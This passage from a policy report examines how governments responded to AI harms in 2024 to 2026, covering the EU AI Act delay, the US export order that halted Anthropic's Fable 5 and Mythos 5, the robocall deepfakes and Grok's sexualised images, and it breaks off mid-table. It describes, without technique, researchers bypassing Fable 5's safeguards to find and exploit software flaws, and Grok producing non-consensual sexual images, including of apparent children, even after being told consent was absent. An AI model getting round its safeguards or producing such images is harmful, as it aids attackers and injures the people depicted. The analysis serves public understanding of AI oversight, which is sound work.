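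The Omnibus even strengthened enforcement in places. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) says the law gave the AI Office exclusive supervision of certain AI systems built on general-purpose models, with powers to carry out inspections and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The Omnibus also banned systems that make intimate images of people without their consent.

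The EU reversed course more slowly and openly than the US did on chip exports. The change needed a published proposal and the agreement of two institutions, which makes European rules harder to abandon suddenly. But companies could also see the likely outcome for eight months, so those that expected a postponement had little reason to spend money preparing for August 2026.

The delay may also have lasting effects. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already on the market before the new date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An employer that installs a recruitment system in November 2027 might therefore use it for years without its developer having to meet the requirements, whereas under the old timetable the system would have had to comply. For public authorities, this exemption is temporary.

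The Commission originally wanted the new dates to depend on when the standards were ready, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, and Legal 500 advises companies not to expect another extension. Companies may doubt that advice if the standards are still unfinished in the autumn of 2027, since the EU has already moved the deadline once, less than a week before it arrived.

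## How did the US government halt a released model within three days?

On Tuesday 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. At 5:21 on Friday afternoon it received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. In response, Anthropic switched both off for every customer worldwide that evening. The European Commission could not yet order a model off the market.

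Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and at its launch called it safe for general use. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), only a small number of trusted partners in a programme called Project Glasswing received Mythos 5, to help them defend computer systems.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since release |
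|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 0 |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence, and Anthropic shuts off both models | 3 |
| 26 June | Commerce lets some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again | 17 |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the licence requirement for both models | 21 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | 22 |

Anthropic understood the order to cover foreign nationals wherever they were, including those it employed. It did not have to cut off Americans, but the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company cut off everybody.

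The government could act this quickly because it used an is-informed letter, as it had for Nvidia's A100 chip in 2022. The halt was also quick because customers used Fable 5 over the internet and had no copy of it, so Anthropic alone could end all use of the model in one evening. If Anthropic had published the model's weights, people would have kept their copies despite Commerce's letter.

Officials were also already familiar with Fable 5 and knew its release was coming. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government was one of several bodies that tested the model's safeguards before the launch, for thousands of hours in total.

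### What the government feared

In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick raised the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models, according to a Reuters report cited in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026). The concern was misuse for cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software weaknesses and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit one.

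David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the government's side, which the law professor Alan Rozenshtein reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Lawfare, 2026). In his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks called the weakness grave, saying it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He presented the export control as a last resort against a company that had put its product ahead of safety.

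Anthropic replied that the weakness was minor. It said the software flaws were simple and already known, and that other public models could find them without anyone bypassing a safeguard. In tests it had run by the end of June, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 all found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet prevent every such bypass, so applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

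From the public evidence, Anthropic is probably right about what the researchers had obtained. It had a strong interest in playing the weakness down, but its claim is specific enough for anyone with Amazon's report to check. The government has apparently published no evidence of its own, and Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the concern.

That does not settle whether officials were right to worry. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and only safeguards keep Fable 5's users from those abilities. An official who learns that someone has got past the safeguards once cannot be sure how far the next person will get. Similarly, *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the American research and advocacy group Center for AI Safety, argues that if people could easily get round Fable's safeguards, the risks might be large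 enough to prompt a government to intervene if any other technology posed them.

Besides training the model to refuse dangerous requests, Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that read each exchange and block anything that looks like a harmful cybersecurity task. It sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless too, so someone who gets past a classifier may only get help with harmless work. Anthropic says this is all that Amazon's researchers achieved. The serious danger would be a universal bypass, which unlocks a whole class of harmful abilities at once. Nobody had found one for Fable 5 by 30 June, but Anthropic expects that people eventually will.

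Some observers suspected that the government was targeting Anthropic for other reasons. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. If GPT-5.5 could do the same things, restricting only Anthropic's models would not keep those abilities from Chinese or Russian intelligence. Two weeks later, however, officials also asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, so they were probably not concerned only with Anthropic.

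### Is using a model over the internet an export?

Lutnick cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of BIS's Export Administration Regulations, lets the agency tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

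The order went much further than that second provision because it applied to foreign nationals from every country. A spy who can pass for a Canadian can probably also pass for an American, and the order did not aim to stop Americans. This weakens one defense the government might offer, that a ban limited to Russians would be useless because a Russian spy would hide their nationality. Mayer Brown, a law firm, calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

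The models may also not count as "technology" under export law, which defines the term as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. A model's weights fit this definition best, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Lutnick did not say which controlled items Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were needed for. The abandoned AI diffusion rule would have controlled such weights directly.

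The hardest question is whether using the model counts as an export. When a person in Toronto types a question into Fable 5, they get an answer back, but the weights stay on servers elsewhere. For foreigners inside the United States, the law treats giving them controlled technology as a "deemed export" to their home country, but only if someone "releases" the technology to them.

*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, gives several reasons to think that answering a question releases nothing. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology alone is not a release. The rules on deemed exports also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can use it to reconstruct the source code that programmers write. This weakens an argument the government might make, that a model's answers are releases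 because a rival could use them for distillation, which means training its own model on the answers to huge numbers of questions. By the same reasoning as for object code, that possibility should not make an answer a release.

BIS's past practice supports the same conclusion. It had long advised that chip rental was not controlled, and its opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 applied the same advice to cloud software. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access.

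Rozenshtein suggests that the controlled technology may be some of the model's answers, such as information needed for a cyberattack, rather than the model itself. Users plainly receive answers, so this reading would remove the doubt about release. The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick's letter named the two models and did not mention particular answers. It also finds sanctions law a weaker alternative basis, partly because Congress has exempted "informational materials" from sanctions.

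The commentators differ partly because they wrote at different times. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* was written without access to the letter. It speculated that Commerce had relied on its powers over weapons of mass destruction, and found the tool familiar but the breadth of the order unprecedented. Rozenshtein, who published on 15 June, also before the letter was public, called the legal basis "plausible", mainly in contrast to the Pentagon's action against Anthropic, which he considered dubious. Bloomberg published the letter the next day, so the Harvard essay could examine its wording, and that essay was the most sceptical.

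The disagreement is narrower than it appears from the headlines. Rozenshtein also doubts that remote use is an export, and he thinks a complete ban on foreign users would need the further justification that Anthropic's filters do not work. None of the three pieces argues that an ordinary user's access to a web service is plainly an export.

Doubts about the order's legality did not slow the halt. Anthropic said publicly that it disagreed with the order but obeyed it within hours. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's powers. Commerce withdrew the licence requirement a week later, which may have left the judge with little to decide.

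### What changed before access returned

Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but relaxing its restrictions first makes sense if the main worry is who is using a model, because the government knew who these partners were.

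Lutnick wrote in a letter on 30 June that a licence was "no longer required" for either model (quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). The order had lasted 18 days. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* gives the same start and end dates.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier against the method in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks this method in more than 99% of cases. When a request is blocked, the user is notified and the request goes to the older Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's own testing body, found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the old ones were already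 that strong, the halt cannot have improved them very much.

How much the halt achieved depends on whose account is right, though both could be partly true. If Anthropic refused to fix the weakness when officials first asked, as Sacks says, the order forced a change that asking had not. If the weakness was as trivial as Anthropic says, the new classifier mostly blocks work that an attacker could do with another model, and it also refuses requests from honest programmers.

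Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report serious bypasses quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued work begun long before June. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic also started drafting a common scale for the severity of a bypass. The scale has four criteria: how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can discover it. Such a scale would have helped on 12 June, when the two sides had no agreed way to tell a minor bypass from a serious one. But the developers are drafting it themselves, and Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion.

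The halt hurt some of the people it was meant to protect. Glasswing partners use Mythos 5 to find flaws in their systems before attackers do. The partners that the government exempted lost access for two weeks, and others, including the foreign ones, were still waiting for it at the end of June. Meanwhile, attackers could still use any of the other models that Anthropic had tested. Rozenshtein also warned that a ban on foreign employees might keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

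Ordinary users lost Fable 5 for nearly three weeks. Anthropic wrote that it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, but did not estimate their losses or its own. The benefit of the halt is even harder to measure. Anthropic said on 12 June that it knew of no bypass that had led to harm, but the model had been public for only three days by then, and a competent intelligence service would have kept any use of a bypass secret.

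### Does the government now approve new models?

On 2 June, ten days before the halt, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI and security. In it he asked developers to give the government new models 30 days before general release, and he divided the testing among several security agencies. Taking part was voluntary. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order.

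After the halt, it was less clear how voluntary the arrangement was. On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested the limited release, and described the limit as a short-term step.

The claim that officials now decide who gets new models comes mainly from a July 2026 CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, which ChinaTechNews reposted. Two unnamed people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was choosing which companies and organisations could use the latest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice. A White House official denied that the White House approves private companies' releases. Constantin (2026) made the same claim about access a day later in *The White House is now deciding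 who gets access to frontier AI*, but may have relied on the same two people.

Some evidence is also on the record, including OpenAI's own statement about GPT-5.6. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* reports that when Fable 5 returned, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it. "Approve" was accurate in that case, because an order was in force and only Lutnick could lift it. Together these sources show that officials influenced who could use the strongest models that summer, but not that every new model needs permission.

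The government has also written a framework for reviewing new models but has not published it. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported that the framework was nearly final, but that it was still unclear how a review would work, which models would count and whether taking part would really be voluntary. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that by September mainly large companies had read it. Open-source developers had mostly not seen it, and a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking the White House to publish it.

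The framework was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Secrecy probably helps officials change the framework quickly, but it also means that a small developer may not know whether the framework applies to its next model, and that outsiders cannot tell whether the government treats companies equally.

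### The White House Accord and its deadlines

On 29 September, Trump signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that the companies "have to self-police", according to ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord*.

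Under the Accord, each company promises four layers of control:

- technical controls that monitor its models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, during training and after release;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an external auditor or evaluator that checks them independently;
- a board committee, separate from management, that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

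The companies also promise to ensure that their models do not break into computer systems in unintended ways, a response to the summer's incidents with OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. The monitoring for cyber, biological and chemical dangers is more relevant to the kind of misuse the government feared in June. But the government will not appoint the auditors, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord sets no single method of testing, so a company can apparently choose both its auditor and how its models are tested.

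Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* lists him alongside the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer Emil Michael, and the director of the government's personnel office. Trump told the Force to keep America ahead in AI, a goal that may sometimes conflict with restricting a company.

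The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the Force's leaders met representatives of the companies. *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, lists what the companies agreed to. By 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for the technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

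Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that a company must hire its auditor by the end of the year, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The Accord also has no clear penalty for missing a deadline. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor calling the agreement a "nonbinding accord".

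| Measure | Date in 2026 | Whom it legally binds |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | 2 June | Federal agencies, but not developers |
| Commerce's letter to Anthropic | 12 June | Anthropic, until 30 June |
| Framework for reviewing new models | Nearly final in late July | Officially nobody |
| White House Accord | 29 September | Nobody |
| Deadlines under the Accord | 3 December | Nobody |

Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) confirmed in October that no single federal statute governs AI, though several bills would put the approval of new models into law.

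A company may still feel that it has little choice about the voluntary measures. *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports Michael as saying that the government would probably use export controls again against a company that does not "cooperate". It objects that nobody has defined cooperation, and that the government need not publish its reasons or meet any set standard before it acts. Its claim that a company therefore cannot turn to the courts goes too far, since one of Anthropic's customers sued within eleven days. But Anthropic had lost the ability to offer customers a model they could use long before any judge could rule.

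Anthropic wrote in its statement of 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Creating such a process would take longer than three days, and using it probably would too, unless Congress also allowed a temporary halt while experts look at the evidence.

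## How fast have governments acted against everyday misuse of AI?

In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which a fake President Biden told them not to vote. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, ruled on AI voices in such calls 18 days later. Governments have mostly been slower to act on fake sexual images of real people. Both kinds of case are more relevant to obedient AI than chip exports are, because the AI did what its user asked and somebody else was hurt.

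### The Biden robocalls

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), he sent it on 20 January to a street magician he knew, who used ElevenLabs software to make the recording in Biden's voice and received $150. The next evening, two days before the state's presidential primary, a calling company made 9,581 calls that told Democrats to "save" their votes for November. The calls appeared to come from the phone of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who was not involved and spent the time until the primary correcting the message.

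| Date | What happened | Days since the calls |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Calls go out on 21 January 2024 | 0 |
| First draft | No published draft, but the FCC had opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls on 15 November 2023 | 67 days before |
| Final rule | FCC adopts its ruling on 2 February and releases it on 8 February | 12 and 18 |
| Application date | Ruling takes effect on 8 February | 18 |
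| First enforcement | FCC orders a phone company to stop carrying illegal robocalls on 6 February | 16 |
| Change in the harm | Unclear | |

The FCC could rule this quickly because it was interpreting an existing law, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". The FCC only had to confirm, in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), that an AI-generated voice counts as artificial. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery explains in *FCC Requires Consent for AI-Generated Cloned Voice Calls* (2024) that callers therefore need consent from the people they call, and that state attorneys general can sue callers who don't get it.

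The FCC had also already opened an inquiry in November 2023, according to Akin Gump's *FCC Ruling on AI-Generated Robocalls Reflects Focus on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its ruling came 85 days after that inquiry began.

The ruling changed less than many reports suggested. Robocalls with AI voices remain legal under the same restrictions as other recorded calls, as another law firm, Wiley, points out in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), though many reports said the FCC had made them illegal. Kramer's message was a recording, so the 1991 law probably covered it even before the ruling.

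The FCC first took enforcement action two days before it released the ruling. It told Lingo Telecom, which had put many of the calls onto the network, to stop. It also told every other American phone company that it could refuse all of Lingo's traffic if Lingo did not act within 48 hours, which few phone companies could survive for long. Investigators had found Lingo by 31 January, although Kramer had assured the magician that nobody could trace the calls. They were able to do so because phone companies can trace a call back from one company to the next.

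### Fines and an acquittal

Punishment took much longer. WBUR's *Company that sent AI calls mimicking Biden's voice to N.H. voters* (2024) reports that Lingo agreed in August 2024 to pay $1 million, half of what the FCC had first proposed. It also promised to check its customers more carefully. In September the FCC fined Kramer $6 million, eight months after the calls. It charged $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls it had verified and doubled the total because the conduct was so serious.

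The FCC based the fine on the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, not on the new ruling. That law forbids displaying a false number in order to defraud or harm people, so the FCC could not have used it to fine Kramer if he had shown his own number, however closely the call imitated Biden.

New Hampshire's prosecutors also relied on older laws, charging Kramer with 11 counts of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate. He admitted creating the calls, but a jury acquitted him on all counts in June 2025, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). The defence argued that the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary. His supporters were asking voters to write his name on the ballot. CBS News' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls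 mimicking Biden* reports that Kramer said he would not pay the FCC's fine.

The regulator's quick response led to a settlement with a phone company and a large fine, which Kramer refused to pay. He said he had made the calls to get the rules on AI changed, and in a sense they did change within three weeks. The primary took place two days after the calls, too soon for any ruling to help the voters who received them. The response may have discouraged other campaigns from trying the same thing, and phone companies now have a reason to find out who their customers are. But it is hard to tell whether cloned-voice calls became rarer, and a scammer abroad who imitates a grandson's voice to call one pensioner is much harder to trace than a consultant who hires an American calling company.

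### What Grok produced

People have used AI to make fake sexual images of real people since about 2017, but for most of that time they needed a specialised app or some skill. In late December 2025, users of the social network X discovered that xAI's chatbot Grok would do it for them in public. They replied to a photograph of a woman with a request to put her in a bikini or a sexual pose, and Grok posted the result.

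There are two main estimates of how many images this produced. The New York Times (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and estimated conservatively that 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, also included men and children and looked at eleven days, from 29 December to 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives its figures. An AI tool classified 12,995 of 20,000 sampled images as sexualised, and CCDH applied that share to all the images Grok had made:

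12,995 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 65%, and 65% of 4.6 million ≈ 3 million

That is about 270,000 images a day. The newspaper estimated 200,000 a day, but its estimate left out men and was meant to be cautious. The two figures are close enough to make the rough scale believable.

Neither figure is a count of victims. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that CCDH did not look at users' prompts, so its total includes images of people who never existed. The total also includes images of people in swimwear, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*, and some users may have edited photographs of themselves. But even if one image in ten showed a real person who had not consented, Grok would have made 300,000 such images in eleven days.

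CCDH also estimated that about 23,000 of the images appeared to show children, roughly one every 41 seconds. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) calls all of these child sexual abuse material, though some may fall outside the legal definition, which varies by country.

### How governments responded to Grok

| Date | Event | Days since 29 December 2025 |
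|---|---|---|
| 9 January 2026 | xAI limits the editing of existing images to paying users | 11 |
| 10 and 11 January | Indonesia, then Malaysia, block Grok | 12 and 13 |
| 12 January | The UK regulator Ofcom opens an investigation of X | 14 |
| 14 January | X restricts Grok's ability to undress real people | 16 |
| 26 January | European Commission opens an investigation of X | 28 |
| 7 May | EU negotiators agree to ban tools that make such images | 129 |
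| 2 December | The EU ban applies | 338 |

Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok, less than two weeks after the flood of images began. The Philippines followed a few days later, and all three restored access by early February after the company promised safeguards. A block is quick because the government only has to instruct internet providers. But it also cuts off people who use the chatbot harmlessly, and it doesn't stop someone in another country from making an image of an Indonesian woman.

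The company made its two main changes within 16 days, one just before Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok and one just after. The first was a poor remedy because anyone who paid could still edit photographs. The second went further but did not end the problem, as Reuters later found that Grok still made sexualised images even when users told it that the person had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. In June, Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear* reported that Grok was still producing sexualised deepfakes of famous women. The blocks, the investigations and the bad publicity came within days of one another, so it is hard to know which of them prompted the changes.

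A gap in the law limited the British investigation. The Online Safety Act covers X, where people shared the images, but Ofcom said in an October 2026 update that it could not investigate how the separate Grok app created them, because the Act covers chatbots only in part. The company still restricted the app after Ofcom approached it, and later stopped British users from making or viewing pornographic images there. Ofcom had no power to demand these changes and got them by asking, although the company may have wanted to please a regulator that was also investigating X.

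Ofcom had not decided by mid-October whether X had broken the law, nine months after it opened the case. If it finds reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, it will send X a provisional view and let X reply before making a final decision. The European Commission's investigation was also unfinished in early December. It falls under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services. Vergnolle reports that X's published risk assessments had never covered Grok, and she asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or should enforce the ones it has.

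Britain's Parliament had also made it a crime, in June 2025, to create a sexual image of an adult without consent. Ministers had to bring the offence into force separately, and they did so seven months later, in February 2026, after the outcry over Grok.

### Users, platforms and makers of tools

Governments differ in whether their laws against sexual deepfakes apply to the person who asks for the image, the platform that spreads it or the company whose tool makes it.

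| Law | Applies from | Users | Platforms | Makers of tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's amended sexual crimes law | October 2024 | May not make, share, keep or watch such images | No duty under this law | No duty |
| US Take It Down Act | May 2025 for users, May 2026 for platforms | May not publish such images or threaten to | Must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request | No duty |
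| EU ban under the AI Act | 2 December 2026 | Covers professional use | No new duty | May not offer tools for this purpose, or tools without reasonable safeguards |

South Korea acted the fastest. In late August 2024 the public learnt that people were swapping fake sexual images of schoolgirls, students and soldiers in groups on the messaging app Telegram. The National Assembly changed the law on 26 September, and the new rules took effect in mid-October, about seven weeks after the outcry. Making a sexual deepfake now carries up to seven years in prison, whether or not the maker meant to share it, and watching one carries up to three. In 2020 South Korea had first outlawed making such images for distribution, so legislators were extending an existing crime.

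The American law took longer. In October 2023 a boy at a Texas high school made fake nude pictures of Elliston Berry, who was 14, and other girls, and shared them on Snapchat. Her family spent months trying to get them taken down, and she became one of the main campaigners for the Take It Down Act. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, 19 months after the pictures appeared. The criminal offence applied at once, but platforms had another year to set up a way for victims to report images. A girl in Berry's position would have waited 31 months for the part of the law that could get her pictures removed. The Act does not regulate the app used to make them.

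Britain is also putting more duties on platforms. In September 2026, Ofcom warned technology companies that they had weeks left to introduce measures to stop the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

The EU targeted the tools themselves. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped write the ban, telling reporters that he wanted to ban the technology instead of reprimanding platforms. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the ban prohibits putting a system on the EU market in order to make sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also prohibits selling a general image tool without reasonable measures to prevent it from making such material.

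The second of these rules directly concerns obedient AI because it requires companies to build systems that refuse certain requests from users. Grok falls under this rule because it was not sold as a tool for undressing people. The rule may not change much for most large developers. Markéta Gregorová, another member of the Parliament, told Tech Policy Press that most AI providers already have such measures and would face very little cost.

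The ban also covers "deployers" who use a system for this purpose. But the AI Act does not count people who use AI for personal, non-professional reasons as deployers, so a schoolboy who uses an app to make a fake nude image of a classmate probably does not break the ban. National criminal law has to cover his case. A separate EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to make it a crime to create and publicly share such images.

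The EU added the ban to the Omnibus, the bill that postponed the high-risk rules. Negotiators agreed on the ban about four months after the Grok images appeared, which is fast for a new prohibition in EU law. They could act that quickly because a suitable bill was already in Parliament. The ban took nine years if measured from 2017.

Each approach has limits. A law that binds users can punish the person most to blame, but only after the harm and only if the police can find him. A duty to remove images limits how far they spread, but a picture can go round a school in much less than 48 hours. Only rules for makers could prevent the image from being created, and they work best against companies with offices, customers and money in the country. When someone runs a free model on his own computer, there is no company in a position to block the image.

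### Have the laws reduced the harm?

On 2 December, the day the EU ban began to apply, nine of the ten most popular websites for undressing people in images with AI were still available in the EU. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports this count by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation. One day is too soon to judge a law, but the sites' operators had known the date since the summer.

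Some countries had nobody to enforce the ban. Fifteen months after the deadline, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not appointed the authorities that the AI Act requires, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays a Politico report. The AI Office can act against some systems itself, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Such a fine would deter xAI more than it would deter an anonymous website owner outside Europe.

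The Commission therefore also turned to the companies that help people find the tools. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the first day it asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps out of their app stores, search results and social networks. This may matter more than the fines, because a site loses most of its customers if they can't find it or pay for it.

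South Korea's experience shows how hard it is to measure results from police figures. Police there recorded 180 cases of sexual deepfakes in 2023 and about 1,200 in 2024. The tools had improved, but victims had also seen the scandal on the news and knew that the police would now take them seriously, so reports could have risen even if the number of images had not. The arrests are easier to interpret. In 2024 police caught 682 suspects, 548 of them teenagers. Police can evidently find many offenders, but it is doubtful that the prospect of a seven-year sentence deters many teenagers.

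It is too early to judge the American rules for platforms, which had applied for less than seven months by December 2026. Counting removed images would not show whether the rules work, because a platform that removes more images than last year might be handling complaints better or might be hosting more such images. Regular surveys on whether people have had such images made of them would be better evidence, though many victims never find out.

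Some evidence suggests that legal action can reduce the supply of tools. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney used existing laws, including California's law against unfair business practices, to sue the operators of 16 undressing websites. The sites had received more than 200 million visits in six months. By June 2025, his office said, ten of them had gone offline or become unreachable in California. That is a better result than the EU had on its first day, but it took about ten months, and an operator who closes one site can open another under a new name.

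## Where have governments been slow, and what explains the difference?

By 4 December 2026, four years after ChatGPT's release, the US Congress had passed no binding law on frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day. Someone could use synthetic DNA to build a dangerous virus, but American rules on orders for it will not fully apply until October 2027, seventeen years after the government's first voluntary guidance. A list of well-known rules leaves out slow cases like these, so it cannot show how often governments act quickly.

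If governments responded quickly to only one new harm in fifty, someone who looked through five hundred harms would still find ten quick responses, enough for a persuasive article.

American state legislatures are a rare case where failed bills can be counted too. According to a count by CCIA, a tech trade group, reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, or about 12%. Anyone who looked only at the 131 laws would think the states were very active. But the count is a poor measure of speed, because legislators often introduce several versions of one idea, and a legislature that rejects a bad bill isn't being slow. CCIA also wants a single national law, so it has a reason to count generously.

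Looking only at fast cases also makes it hard to tell why they were fast. If every fast regulator already had the legal power it needed, that power looks like the cause, but slow regulators may have had it too.

### Congress

Members of Congress have written plenty of bills. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill that would require the Department of Energy to test advanced AI systems and bar developers from selling them until they met the bill's safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). Fines would start at $1 million a day. Nine months later the bill was still with the committee that first received it, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

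In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that a single bill covering so many subjects would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so Obernolte and Trahan split it up. The House Science Committee approved eleven of the resulting bills in July. None had reached the House floor by 17 September, when Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". The safety rules for frontier models went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which was waiting for a hearing in another committee.

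The House then left Washington until after the November elections, although more than a hundred Democrats had asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel the break and hold a vote on AI safeguards. Johnson had said that AI legislation could not be rushed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that existed by early December. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models.

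| Proposal | Who would test the models | Main power over developers | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
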